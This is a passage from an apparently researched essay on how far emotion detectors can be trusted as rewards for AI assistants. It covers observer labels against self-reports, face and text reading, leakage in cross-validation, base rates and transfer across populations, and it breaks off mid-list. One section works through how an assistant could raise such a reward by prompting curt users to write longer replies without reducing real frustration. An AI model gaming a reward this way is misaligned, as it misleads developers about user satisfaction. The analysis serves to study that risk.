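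Porayska-Pomsta, Mavrikis and colleagues (2013) explain in *Knowledge Elicitation Methods for Affect Modelling in Education* that when trained observers agree, researchers can be fairly confident that their labels all refer to the same thing. Researchers can be less confident of this with self-reports, because one student's "frustrated" may be another's "confused". But agreement between observers doesn't show that their labels are correct, because they use the same method. If their training taught them that slumping means boredom, they will both label a slumped student as bored even when the student is thinking hard. Showing that the labels capture boredom takes a different kind of evidence, such as the student's own report.

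Observers also miss emotions that people hide. Porayska-Pomsta and colleagues say this is seldom a problem with young learners but can be a serious one with adults, who are more likely to mask their emotions. Fine distinctions are also difficult. In one study they cite, two observers of an educational game couldn't consistently separate pride or shame from admiration or reproach towards the game's virtual helper, though they were better at telling positive emotions from negative ones. A reward that needs only "pleased" or "displeased" may therefore have better labels than one that treats confusion and frustration differently. That would be a problem for a tutor, since confusion can be a useful part of learning.

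Self-reports have weaknesses too. Learners may not want to admit frustration if it makes them look incapable, or boredom if it might upset the researcher. They can report only the feelings they notice. Children under about eight have a crude understanding of emotions, so their reports are hard to rely on. Asking people about frustration may also add to it. When researchers interrupted 166 people every two minutes during a short essay to ask how they felt, 30% later said the questions were somewhat frustrating and 5% very frustrating.

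### Observers and students in Crystal Island

Zambrano, Nasiar and colleagues (2024), in *Says Who?*, collected observers' labels and self-reports from the same students. Over two days, 124 middle school students played Crystal Island, a game that teaches microbiology through an outbreak investigation. Two certified observers made 1,716 BROMP observations. A character in the game occasionally texted the students to ask how they felt, and they picked an answer on a virtual phone, which produced 547 self-reports.

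The observers recorded engaged concentration more than 80% of the time and boredom close to 5% of the time. The students said they were focused in 28.9% of their reports and bored in 31.7%. Part of this gap may come from timing, because the observers checked students in a fixed order, while students mostly got the game's question at milestones in the story. But earlier research also found much more boredom in self-reports than in observers' records, so timing is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

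Because the two methods sampled different moments, Zambrano and colleagues compared detectors instead of raw labels. They trained one set on the observations and another on the self-reports, using the same log features, and ran both on 15,964 clips of 20 seconds. When tested against their own kind of label, the observer-based detectors had AUCs of 0.67 to 0.80 and the self-report detectors had AUCs of 0.67 to 0.79. But the two detectors for each state correlated only weakly with each other, at 0.01 for confusion, 0.09 for boredom, 0.16 for frustration, 0.20 for concentration and 0.24 for delight. A developer who had only one kind of label would have seen a decent AUC and missed this disagreement.

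The two boredom detectors could correlate at only 0.09 even if they measured the same boredom. If each correlated with it at 0.3, and their errors were independent, they would correlate with each other at 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Noise less easily explains why the self-report boredom detector correlated more strongly, at 0.17, with the observer-based *confusion* detector. Zambrano and colleagues suggest that a student with little confidence or interest may get stuck and look confused, but experience this as boredom.

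They also compared the detectors with surveys and with tests taken before and after the game. Self-efficacy here means students' belief that they can do well in science, and situational interest is their interest in the activity itself.

| Boredom detector trained on | Self-efficacy | Situational interest | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reports | −0.29 | −0.31 | −0.23 |
| Observers' labels | −0.14 | −0.27 | −0.39 |

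Only the self-report detector had a statistically significant correlation with self-efficacy, and only the observer-based one with learning. Zambrano and colleagues take this as a sign that self-reports pick up lasting qualities such as motivation, while observers pick up what is happening in the moment. Features describing students' general tastes in video games appeared more often in the self-report detectors, which partly fits this reading.

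The difference between the detectors is less certain than it looks in the table. In *The Influence of Different Measurement Approaches on Student Affect Transitions*, Nasiar, Zambrano and colleagues (2024) report that only 46 of the 124 students took both knowledge tests. With 46 students, the approximate 95% confidence interval for the −0.39 is −0.61 to −0.11, which easily includes the other detector's −0.23. The interval for the −0.29 also includes −0.14. Nasiar and colleagues found the opposite pattern in how affective states followed one another. The self-report detectors distinguished the students who gained most from those who gained least (p = 0.04), while the observer-based detectors did not (p = 0.11). This is weak evidence because the two groups had only six and nine students, but it is a reason not to conclude that observers' labels, rather than self-reports, track learning.

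Researchers disagree about what a low correlation like this means. Porayska-Pomsta and colleagues describe the older view that self-reports and observers' labels must correlate strongly before researchers can say they measure the same construct. Zambrano and colleagues reject that requirement. They draw on the theory that an emotion is a cluster of inner and outer signals that people learn to name, and conclude that both labels can be right even when they differ. For example, a student who works at material they find dull may report being "bored" while the observer records "engaged concentration".

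The example is convincing, and it probably describes many real students. But the newer view makes mistakes hard to find. If any disagreement between two labels can be read as two true signals, it is no longer evidence against either label, and the labels have to be checked against outcomes such as learning. The Crystal Island outcome data are too limited for that. A developer would also still have to choose which signal to train on, because observer-style labels would favour answers that keep students looking busy, while self-reports would favour answers after which students say they are not bored.

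### What a face reveals

Classroom observers and the judges of AutoTutor sessions both relied partly on faces. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence for inferring emotion from faces. For a scowl to reveal anger, people would have to scowl reliably when angry and mainly when angry, across situations and cultures.

The review found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance. But expressions of the same emotion varied a good deal across cultures, situations and even people in the same situation. Barrett has said that people scowl less than 30% of the time when angry. The same expression can also go with different emotions, or with none. For example, a student who frowns at a number sequence may just be concentrating.

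Cowen, Sauter and colleagues defended expression reading in a reply in the same journal, *Mapping the Passions* (2019). They argued that most of the criticism applies to a crude theory with six emotions and one typical face for each. They said people distinguish dozens of emotions and express them through blends of face, voice and posture, so the failure of the six-face theory doesn't show that expressions are uninformative. For *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), Cowen and colleagues used a neural network to study six million videos from 144 countries. Particular expressions tended to occur in particular contexts, such as weddings or fireworks, and about 70% of this pattern held across 12 world regions.

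That is good evidence that facial expressions are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence about feelings, because nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt. The two sides also disagree less than the papers' titles suggest, since both accept that faces carry some information and that context matters. Much of the dispute concerns emotions such as anger, fear and disgust, which Graesser and colleagues consider of little relevance to learning, so it applies only indirectly to confusion and boredom. The defenders' case is strongest when an observer can combine face, voice, posture and situation, but an assistant that receives only typed messages has just the situation and the words.

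### Authors and readers of text

Many datasets for training detectors of emotion in text contain labels from outside readers. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, tested how well such readers' labels match the author's own. They asked 123 social media users in the United States to submit a total of 729 of their own recent posts and to mark every emotion each post expressed, from a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral". Six other people labelled each post from a screenshot. Three of them shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same task.

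Li and colleagues took a majority vote among the human readers and another among the models, then compared each with the author's own labels. The kappas ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. Agreement was among the highest for anger, love and sadness, and close to zero for relief and realization. The table gives three other measures, averaged over the emotions. Precision is the share of the readers' labels that the author also chose, recall is the share of the author's labels that the readers found, and F1 combines the two.

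| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with 7 broad groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Readers unlike the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The models outperformed the human readers mainly because they identified more of the authors' emotions. They were no more precise, and they tended to choose more labels. They labelled 0.1% of posts neutral, compared with 6.3% for the authors. In at least half of the posts, none of the emotions that readers unlike the author settled on matched any of the author's. Merging the 28 categories into seven broad groups raised everyone's F1 scores, but they stayed near 0.5, so confusion between similar emotions such as joy and excitement explains only some of the mismatch.

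The language models also agreed with each other more than the human readers did, much as the trained judges had in the AutoTutor study. All five models gave the same yes-or-no answer in 84% of cases on average, compared with 70% for the human readers, though unanimity was harder for the readers because there were more of them. A developer who checks one model's emotion labels against another's would find high agreement but learn little about what the author felt.

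The posts that readers labeled the same way as their authors usually named the feeling or made it obvious, with words such as "happy" or "thank you". The posts they misjudged often lacked such clues. One author wrote "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove." and marked it as love, excitement and optimism. Other authors chose "neutral" for posts full of emotional language. A detector that made the first kind of mistake would miss emotion, and one that made the second would reward or punish an assistant for a figure of speech.

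Several features of the study limit how far its result applies to a reward. Authors labelled the emotion they thought their own post *expressed*, up to a year after writing it, and not what they had felt. The study therefore did not test whether the expressed emotion matched the felt one. The researchers also flagged 9.2% of the author labels as clear mismatches with the post, but kept them because nobody could check them. Posts come with little context, whereas a chat message such as "doesnt work, its a differnt sequence" follows the answer that provoked it, so readers of a whole conversation might do better. Newer models may also read hints better than the older ones in the study, but no model can reliably recover an emotion that the author left out of the text.

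### Users' own reports in conversations with chatbots

Judging by classifier labels, conversations with assistants contain far less open emotion than social media posts. *CLiVR* (2025) describes a virtual reality system in which people practise conversations with AI-powered patients. Seven classifiers labelled its users' 427 utterances, and each rated between 82% and 93% of them neutral. They differed much more on the rest. A classifier built on the language model BERT marked 4.2% of all utterances as negative (about 18), while GPT-4o-mini marked 0.2% (one). Three BERT-type classifiers agreed with each other almost perfectly but only moderately with the larger language models.

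If the developer of CLiVR used negative emotion as a penalty, there would be either one penalty or 18, depending on the classifier. No one can say which number is closer to the truth, because the researchers didn't ask the users how they felt.

*Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026) collected users' reports of their own emotions and used them to evaluate detectors that analyze faces and text. Before talking to the agent, nine of the 20 users reported calmness, seven attention, three a neutral state and one surprise. After a first conversation designed to evoke varied emotions, the most common answers were attention (five users), sadness (three) and calmness (three). The paper treats these reports as an objective "ground truth" for users' inner states, which overstates their reliability given the known weaknesses of self-report. The categories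 are also a problem because calm and attentive people may look and write much like neutral ones, so it is unclear whether a detector that labels a calm user neutral is wrong.

*AttuneBench* (2026), a benchmark of emotional intelligence for language models, comes closest to the comparison needed to check a reward based on inferred emotion, which is between a model's inferences and the user's own reports. People annotated their own conversations with a chatbot, including shifts in their mood, and models tried to predict those annotations across 200 conversations. The models did worst on emotion tags. In a small pilot, three human annotators tried the same task on seven of the conversations, and each predicted the mood tags better than every model.

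Li and colleagues found the opposite order, with models ahead of human readers. But the humans in the pilot had no general advantage. On yes-or-no annotations they scored between 0.74 and 0.81, no better than the best model for each conversation. They also did badly at identifying the users' goals, possibly because they ticked too few boxes. With seven conversations, a few different labels could change the ranking.

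A developer could run a larger version of this comparison on an ordinary product by asking a small random sample of users how they felt about the last answer. The detector's agreement with those users, measured by kappa, would be a better guide to its errors than its agreement with another model, even if some users hid their annoyance out of politeness.

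## Prediction studies of detector accuracy

Researchers usually test a detector by hiding some of the labels from it and counting how often it predicts them correctly. The same detector can score very well or very poorly depending on which labels they hide.

### Holding out people

The standard procedure is cross-validation. In the five-fold version, a researcher divides the data into five parts, fits the detector on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. The average score estimates how well the detector would do on new data.

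If a researcher assigns messages or clips to the training and test sets at random, most people will have data in both. The detector can then identify a person by their habits, such as leaving out apostrophes, and predict the emotion that person usually felt. Suppose half of the students in a data set are bored in 90% of their clips and the other half in 10%. A detector that can tell the students apart, but has learned nothing about the signs of boredom, would be right 90% of the time and have an AUC of 0.90. On new students it would do no better than chance. Student-level cross-validation prevents this by keeping all of a student's data in the same fold.

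Leaks like this have misled researchers before. Botelho, Baker and Heffernan describe a case from a related problem, predicting whether a student will get the next exercise right, in *Improving Sensor-Free Affect Detection Using Deep Learning* (2017). A neural network at first seemed far better than older methods. Other researchers then found that the data contained duplicate data points, so the network was partly predicting answers it had already seen. Its advantage disappeared without the duplicates.

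A random split is reasonable if the assistant will keep serving people who have already supplied labels, because what the detector learned about their habits will still be useful. Most users of a public assistant will never have labelled anything, so when the detector supplies a reward, the relevant score is its score on people it wasn't trained on.

### Detectors in tutoring systems

In 2008, researchers on the AutoTutor project tried to infer students' states from features of the tutoring dialogue. Their best classifier distinguished boredom, confusion, flow, frustration and neutral with 42% accuracy, compared with 20% by chance. Without neutral, accuracy was 54%, compared with 25% by chance. Corrected for chance as kappa is, these figures are about 0.28 and 0.39. The classifiers did better on trained judges' labels than on those of the students or their peers, so the highest scores overstate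 how well the classifiers could recover what students themselves reported. The chance levels also imply that each state was equally common in the test, whereas frustration is rare in real sessions. Adding posture and facial features later raised kappa at regular 20-second intervals only to 0.29, from 0.22 for the best single source.

Cameras and posture sensors are awkward to use in schools, and many later detectors used only logs of students' answers, pauses and hint requests. Ryan Baker and colleagues built such detectors for Cognitive Tutor Algebra in 2012, and similar detectors followed for several tutoring systems. According to Botelho and colleagues, these detectors did better than chance and were useful for studying groups of students, but were often too inaccurate to use for deciding when a tutor should step in.

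Botelho and colleagues hoped to improve on this with recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one moment to the next. They used 7,663 BROMP observations of 646 ASSISTments students and split the data by student. The average AUC rose from 0.66, the best earlier result on the same data, to 0.77 or 0.78 depending on the type of network. Kappa, however, fell from 0.25 to between 0.19 and 0.21. The results for the type with the highest kappa were:

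| State | Share of clips | AUC | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged concentration | about 80% | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Boredom | 12% | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Frustration | 4% | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| Confusion | 4% | 0.72 | 0.09 |

Unlike AUC, kappa depends on the threshold above which the detector counts a state as present, here 0.5. The network seldom gave a rare state a score above 0.5, so the researchers stretched its outputs to fill the range from 0 to 1. A stretched score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of students with that score are frustrated. If a developer subtracted the score from 1 to get a reward, the reward would rank answers, but its size would have no clear meaning.

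Botelho and colleagues suggest that the network separates confused students from others fairly well but that no single cutoff works well for it. A better cutoff could hardly help with frustration. If the scores of frustrated clips and of all other clips follow normal curves of equal width, the highest possible kappa with an AUC of 0.76 and a base rate of 4% is about 0.17. At the cutoff that gives this kappa, the detector would find about a quarter of the frustrated clips, and fewer than one in five of the clips it flagged would be frustrated. Duplicating training sequences that contained rare states, a common remedy, reduced the kappa for frustration to 0.01.

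Jiang, Bosch and colleagues, in *Expert Feature-Engineering vs. Deep Neural Networks* (2018), tested whether the network or the choice of features limited accuracy. They observed 93 sixth-grade students using Betty's Brain, in which students teach a virtual character by drawing a map of causes and effects. One set of detectors used up to 249 researcher-designed features, such as the number of long pauses after a quiz. The other set used neural networks that received little more than a record of which actions the student took every three seconds. The average A′ on unseen students was 0.634 for the designed features and 0.640 for the networks. The difference comes entirely from a detector of off-task behaviour, and both averages are 0.616 over the five affective states.

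The networks were better than the other approach at detecting delight (0.65 against 0.57) and worse at detecting frustration (0.57 against 0.63), and neither scored above 0.57 for confusion. These scores are probably slightly too high, because the researchers reported the best of several models for each state. Jiang and colleagues note that their detectors did worse than those for Cognitive Tutor, and suspect this is because the task is more open-ended. Most actions in an algebra tutor are right or wrong, but a student can succeed in many ways in Betty's Brain, and confused students may not act differently from others. Conversation with a general assistant is even more open-ended than Betty's Brain.

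A much larger data set did not produce accurate detectors either. Hutt, Grafsgaard and D'Mello (2019), in *Time to Scale*, used 133,966 labels of 18 states from 69,174 students on the mathematics platform Algebra Nation. With fewer than two labels per student on average, a detector has little chance to learn individual habits. The rank correlation between predictions and labels averaged 0.25, ranging from 0.08 for surprise to 0.34 for happiness. Squaring the average suggests that the predictions captured roughly 6% of the variation in students' reports. The features were deliberately generic, such as watching a video or taking a quiz, so more detailed logs might have produced better predictions.

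### Language models as detectors

A prompted language model has not been trained on the data set's labels, so it cannot carry what it learned about a person's habits from training into the test. Researchers can still inflate its measured accuracy by adjusting the prompt on the test conversations. For such a model, the source of the labels matters more than how the data are split into training and test sets.

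Detectors get some of their best results on whole conversations labelled by outside observers. In Hernandez Caralt and colleagues' test on the booking system, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.83 for frustrated conversations. Averaged over frustrated and calm conversations, its F1 was 0.86 when it read the whole conversation and 0.67 when it read only the user's last message. Adding two worked examples to the prompt cut the share of frustrated conversations it found from 96% to 66%, but raised the share of its alarms that were right from 74% to 92%. A developer who edits the prompt may therefore change the reward considerably without meaning to.

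Short replies are much harder to classify. In *Does the Voice Matter?*, Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 714 patient turns from 30 calls made by an automated agent for eye-care follow-up. Three annotators labelled six of the calls and one labelled the rest, all from the recordings. Across all the service's calls, about 59% of patient turns were one or two words long. From the transcript, each model found only three or four of the 39 one-word turns labelled frustrated. One patient said "No." twice within minutes, once frustrated and once not, and the word alone doesn't show which was which.

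Sound helped only under particular conditions. When instructed to listen to how the patient spoke, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23 of the 39 frustrated turns. It also flagged 77 of the 278 one-word turns that were not frustrated, so 23% of the turns it flagged were frustrated. With a neutral instruction, it found four. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash found four even with the instruction to listen. The eight models in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* behaved similarly with synthetic speech. Seven detected strong acted anger, but none reported mild frustration in a voice unless the words also expressed it.

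Michael and colleagues also trained classifiers on the recordings and tested them on held-out patients. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 71.6%, the average of its accuracy on frustrated and on other turns. A classifier that used only word count reached 57%. One of the trained classifiers detected 15 of the 21 frustrated one-word turns in the first six calls, but neither detected any of the 18 in the other 24 calls. An overall score clearly hid this failure. The researchers can't explain the difference, because the two sets of calls also differed in difficulty, in who labelled them and in how common frustration was.

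Agreement with users' own labels is lower still. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 English conversations in which ChatGPT users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. Of 824 user messages, 17.8% followed such an answer. Detectors were scored by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged messages that are correct, averaged as the cutoff is loosened to catch more cases. Random guessing would score 17.8%, while GPT-5.1 scored 26% from the user's message and small BERT models trained on the data scored up to 33%.

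One of those small models also scored 32% when it read only the assistant's answer, without the user's reply. The reply therefore added almost nothing to that model's score, though scores varied by several points between splits. Some replies contain little sign of how the user felt. One user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick and then for "5 more", but marked the answer between the two requests as dissatisfying. Saito and colleagues split their data by message, so the same user's messages could appear in both the training and test sets, and the trained models' scores may be too high. GPT-5.1 was not trained on the data, so the split did not affect its score.

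*AttuneBench* gives little reason to expect that a stronger model would do better than GPT-5.1, which is no longer a leading model. The eleven participants chose their emotion tags from 20 words in a standard mood questionnaire. Ten of the eleven models that predicted these tags, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored almost the same on exact F1, between 0.133 and 0.141. With partial credit for similar emotions, the best score was 0.278. The best model predicted which of two responses a participant preferred in 65% of cases, against 50% by chance.

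Models do better with broad ratings of a whole interaction. In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026), five language models rated people's conversations with a robot. Their satisfaction ratings had correlations of 0.18 to 0.65 with the participants' own. For enjoyment, the correlations were 0.46 to 0.72, and more capable models did better. The models were too positive on the whole, overrating participants' comfort by almost a point on a five-point scale. A constant bias would not change which answer gets the highest reward, but it would mislead a developer who used the average rating to judge whether users were content.

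The evidence on tutoring dialogues is thinner. *Ensembling Large Language Models to Characterize Affective Dynamics in Student-AI Tutor Dialogues* (2025) labels each turn by a vote among several models, which cannot reveal a mistake the models share. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) therefore compares models' diagnoses of students in school mathematics sessions with each other and with human judgements. Its uncertainty category, which has "I don't know" and "Um" as examples, also covers technical trouble, so even a correct "uncertainty" label would not show that a student was confused about the mathematics.

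The tests used different systems, people and definitions, so their scores are not strictly comparable. Still, detectors scored highest on whole conversations and lowest on single messages, so a reward that reacts to each message has to rely on their least accurate judgments.

### What a good detector does to 1,000 messages

Suppose a detector flags 70% of frustrated messages (its sensitivity) and does not flag 90% of the others (its specificity). If its scores for the two groups follow normal curves, this corresponds to an AUC of about 0.90, higher than that of any of the tutoring detectors. The developer runs it on 1,000 messages, of which 50 are truly frustrated.

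| | Frustrated | Not frustrated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 | 95 | 130 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 855 | 870 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The detector classifies 35 + 855 = 890 messages correctly, an accuracy of 89%. A detector that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate. Chance agreement is 0.13 × 0.05 + 0.87 × 0.95 = 0.833, so kappa is (0.89 − 0.833)/(1 − 0.833) ≈ 0.34. Of the 130 messages the detector flags, 35 (27%) are flagged correctly.

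If an answer earns a reward of 0 when the detector flags the user's reply and 1 otherwise, nearly three-quarters of the answers that earn 0 went to users who were not frustrated, and 15 of the 50 answers that did frustrate users still earn 1. The reward's correlation with true frustration is about −0.39, so frustration accounts for only about 15% of the reward's variance.

Random mistakes alone don't necessarily ruin the training, because answers followed by frustration still receive an average reward of 0.3, compared with 0.9 for other answers. Systematic mistakes can do more damage. Suppose a fifth of users type curtly, and the detector wrongly flags 30% of their calm messages as frustrated but only 5% of other people's. The overall false-alarm rate is still 10%, and the table doesn't change.

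The assistant can now raise its reward by getting people to write longer replies, perhaps by ending each answer with a friendly question. If half of the calm, curt replies became longer, 95 messages would each be 25 percentage points less likely to raise an alarm, and the detector would raise about 24 fewer alarms. Preventing a case of real frustration removes only 0.6 of an alarm on average (0.7 − 0.1), so the assistant would have to prevent 40 of the 50 cases to gain as much. The developer can't see this problem in the accuracy or the kappa, because both are the same whether the false alarms are random or not.

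The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common frustration is. In *Active Learning for a Classroom Observer who Can't Time Travel*, Zambrano, Baker and Lan report that observers recorded frustration in 9.3% of observations at one school that used ASSISTments and 0.8% at another. With the same sensitivity and specificity, 42% of the detector's alarms would be correct at the first school and 5% at the second.

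The same caution applies to GPT-4o's good result on the booking system. About a third of those conversations were frustrated, because the researchers had chosen two phases of the service where frustration was common. The model detected 96% of the frustrated conversations and correctly classified 83% of the others as not frustrated. If only 5% of conversations were frustrated, the same rates would produce 48 correct alarms and about 162 false ones per 1,000 conversations, and the share of alarms that were correct would fall from 74% to 23%.

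### Ceilings and causes

Errors in the labels limit the score that even a perfect detector can get. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), people recruited online read pairs of dialogues and chose the one that the user would find more satisfying. Two people judging the same pair agreed at a kappa of only 0.19. If kappa behaves roughly like a correlation and the raters' errors are independent, a detector that captured everything the raters had in common would agree with any one of them at √0.19 ≈ 0.44. Two language models averaged 0.34 with the raters, which is higher than the raters' agreement with each other and not far below this ceiling. But the raters were guessing at someone else's satisfaction, so this doesn't show that either they or the models were right.

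Noisy labels can also make a detector look worse than it is, since some of the 95 false alarms might be cases of frustration that the labeller missed. More labellers per message would reduce that kind of error, but not a systematic gap between outsiders' labels and users' own. In the customer-service chats of *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), agreement between participants' own emotion labels and those of outside annotators averaged 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. A detector that perfectly reproduced one annotator's labels would score 100% in cross-validation but agree with the participants at about 0.21. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) trains speech models on listeners' labels and tests them on the speakers' own reports, which would reveal such a gap.

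A detector can also accurately predict a feeling that the assistant did not cause. The neural networks for Betty's Brain received the time since the start of the session as an input. If students get bored towards the end of a lesson whatever the software does, that input improves the prediction, but a reward based on the prediction would penalise the assistant towards the end of every lesson. Similarly, the finding that an assistant's answer predicts dissatisfaction does not show that the answer caused it, because hard requests could produce both poor answers and unhappy users.

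Michael and colleagues identified frustrated patients partly by searching for calls in which people said they did not want to talk to an automated clinician. A perfect detector would correctly flag those patients as frustrated, but the reward would then penalize whatever question the agent had just asked, even if the question had not caused the frustration.

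## Transfer tests in new populations, years and settings

Cross-validation by student tests a detector on students outside its training data, but they usually attend the same schools, use the same version of the software and take the same lessons as the students in that data. A public assistant has users of every age in many countries, and a detector trained on some of them will score them all. Population validity is how well a detector keeps its accuracy in groups it was not trained on.

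The best-known test of transfer between student populations used data from ASSISTments, a mathematics tutor. In *Population Validity for Educational Data Mining Models* (2014), Ocumpaugh, Baker and colleagues built detectors of boredom, confusion, frustration and engaged concentration from 69 features of the tutor's logs, using classroom observers' records as labels. The students attended urban, rural and suburban schools in the northeastern United States. *Ensuring Reliability of Educational Data Mining Detectors for Diverse Populations of Learners*, an earlier summary of the work by Baker, Ocumpaugh and colleagues, describes the urban students as mostly Latino with lower incomes, the rural students as mostly White with lower incomes, and the suburban students as mostly White or East Asian with high incomes.

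The researchers trained each detector on students from one group, then tested it on new students from that group and on students from the other two.

| Detector tested on | Average kappa | Average A′ |
|---|---|---|
| New students from its own group | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| Students from another group | 0.03 | 0.52 |

The detectors did hardly better than guessing in another group, even though all the students lived in one region of one country and used the same mathematics software. A developer who had tested only on unseen urban students would not have found this problem.

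This could happen if, for example, a run of hint requests is a sign of frustration at one school but not at another, where the teacher has told everyone to use the hints.

### How the pooled average hid the failure

Training on all three groups together did little to solve the problem for rural students. Baker and colleagues trained detectors this way and reported an average kappa of 0.24 and an A′ of 0.66, about as good as detectors built and tested within one group. They took this as evidence that the pooled detectors worked for all three populations. But the 2014 paper broke the kappa down by group, and it was 0.18 for urban students, 0.16 for suburban students and 0.06 for rural students.

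The overall kappa is higher than the kappa for any of the three groups, which average 0.13. This can happen because a kappa calculated on everyone together also rises when a detector distinguishes between the groups. Suppose half the clips come from a school where students are bored 30% of the time, and half from a school where they are bored 2% of the time. A detector that uses only the school flags 30% of clips at random in the first and 2% in the second. Its kappa is 0 at each school, but across both schools it matches the labels on 77% of clips, against 73% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.15.

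The effect depends on a large gap between the groups. Observers recorded frustration rates of 9.3% and 0.8% at two ASSISTments schools, and with those rates the same method gives a kappa of only 0.04. So the effect may explain some of the 0.24, but probably not all of it.

Accuracy of this kind is no use in a reward, because the reward would penalise the assistant according to which school the student attends, however the assistant answers.

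### A reassuring result from 69,174 students

Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello (2019) reached a much more optimistic conclusion about transfer in *Generalizability of Sensor-Free Affect Detection Models in a Longitudinal Dataset*. They used self-reports from Algebra Nation, the platform also used in *Time to Scale*, and clustered its 69,174 students by their typical use of the platform and by demographic features. Detectors trained on one cluster did about as well on the others, and training a separate detector for each cluster gave only a small advantage over one detector for everybody. Detectors trained on algebra students also worked for 28,458 geometry students, as Hutt and colleagues had found.

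The two studies may disagree for several reasons, the simplest being sample size. Jensen and colleagues simulated smaller training sets and found that models trained on fewer than 1,500 cases were unstable, which made transfer tests hard to interpret. Classroom observations are expensive, and dividing them among three groups soon leaves training sets of about that size. If 4% of 1,500 labels are frustration, the detector has 60 examples to learn from. But an unstable detector should also do badly on new students from its own group, where the ASSISTments detectors still scored 0.26.

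The number of schools may matter more than the number of students. A detector fitted to a few schools can pick up local habits shared by everyone there. It will then pass a test on unseen students from those schools and fail elsewhere.

The features also differed. Algebra Nation's detectors used 22 generic ones, counted over the five minutes before each self-report. Pausing a video probably means much the same everywhere, while detailed features of hints and wrong answers depend more on how a class uses the tutor. Having little accuracy to lose can't fully explain why the generic detectors transferred. Their predictions had an average correlation of only 0.25 with the self-reports, but the ASSISTments detectors started from a roughly comparable kappa of 0.26 and lost nearly all of it.

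The labels are a third possible explanation. Observers in different schools may interpret the same slouch differently, and a detector trained on labels from one school would then disagree with observers in another. Self-reports avoid this problem. However, they may also transfer more easily because they partly reflect lasting attitudes to the subject rather than current emotion, as Zambrano and colleagues suspected in Crystal Island. Detectors trained on observers' labels have also sometimes transferred well.

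I find the way the groups were defined the most convincing explanation. The ASSISTments groups differed in school, income, ethnicity and surroundings. Jensen and colleagues' clusters could draw students from the same schools, so a detector trained on one cluster may already have covered the teachers and routines of the others. Training a detector on some of Algebra Nation's school districts and testing it on the rest could check this. Until then, the two results are compatible, because a detector can work across groups within a platform's existing schools and still fail in a new kind of school.

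### Faces across days, classes and groups

Log features are specific to one piece of software, but facial movements are not. Bosch, D'Mello and colleagues (2016), in *Using Video to Automatically Detect Learner Affect in Computer-Enabled Classrooms*, therefore hoped that face-based detectors would transfer better. They filmed 137 eighth- and ninth-grade students at one school playing a physics game while observers recorded the students' affective states. Every transfer test used students who were not in the training data.

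Detectors trained on one day and tested on another had an average AUC of 0.627 for affective states, compared with 0.640 when trained and tested on the same day. Testing in new class periods, with different lighting and different people in the room, lowered performance by about 2 percentage points. Detectors based on skin conductance and heart rate have transferred less well, because those readings shift from day to day with mood and exercise.

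It was an easy test, though, because the two days were only three days apart. Even so, Bosch, D'Mello and colleagues report in *Temporal Generalizability of Face-Based Affect Detection in Noisy Classroom Environments* that frustration fell from 16.4% to 11.3% of observations between the days, and confusion from 3.9% to 1.2%. Accuracy held up better than the ranking of facial features by usefulness, which correlated between the two days at only about 0.25 for confusion and 0.27 for boredom.

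Across demographic groups, the detectors seemed to do remarkably well. The average AUC was 0.730 when they trained on one gender and tested on the other, against 0.724 within a gender. Two researchers also judged each student's ethnicity from the video and divided the class into Caucasian and non-Caucasian students. The average across that line was 0.722. (These averages look higher than the ones across days partly because they include delight, the easiest state to detect, which observers recorded only on the second day.)

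Some detectors did better on the other group. The confusion detector trained on Caucasian students scored 0.673 on new Caucasian students and 0.766 on non-Caucasian ones. Bosch and colleagues attribute such gains to the states being more common in the training group than in the test group. Chance seems to me at least as good an explanation. Confusion made up 1.5% of the non-Caucasian students' observations, so if the software found their faces about as often as other students' faces, the 0.766 depends on only about eight moments of confusion. The averages are still good evidence that these detectors' performance did not drop sharply, as that of the ASSISTments detectors did. But both groups in each comparison shared a school, a game and a room, much as Jensen and colleagues' clusters shared a platform.

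Other tests give more reason for caution. Bosch and colleagues cite an engagement detector trained on 26 Black students. Its AUC fell from 0.729 to 0.691 when it was tested on eight White and Asian American students. Ashwin and Biswas (2024) found that facial detectors misclassified students with darker skin more often.

The gap between acted and real emotion can be much larger than the gap between groups. Hoque and colleagues found that people who acted frustration smiled in 10% of cases, while people who were really frustrated smiled in 90%. A detector trained on actors would misclassify most of those frustrated people as happy, and an assistant that had just annoyed them would receive a high reward.

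### How students describe themselves

Researchers can test only the groups they think of, so *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Affect Detectors with Constructed Categories of Student Identity* (Nasiar, Belitz and colleagues, 2025) drew its groups from students' descriptions of themselves. Students at a small northeastern city's schools took the Twenty Statements Test, which asks people to answer "Who am I?" twenty times. Some wrote about gender or nationality, and others wrote that they were good at math, kind, or shy. The researchers sorted the answers into categories and compared the accuracy of four detectors across them. The detectors used logs from MATHia, another mathematics tutor, and the final analysis covered 95 students.

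Some of the differences were large:

- The confusion detector had an AUC of 0.72 for boys and 0.62 for girls.
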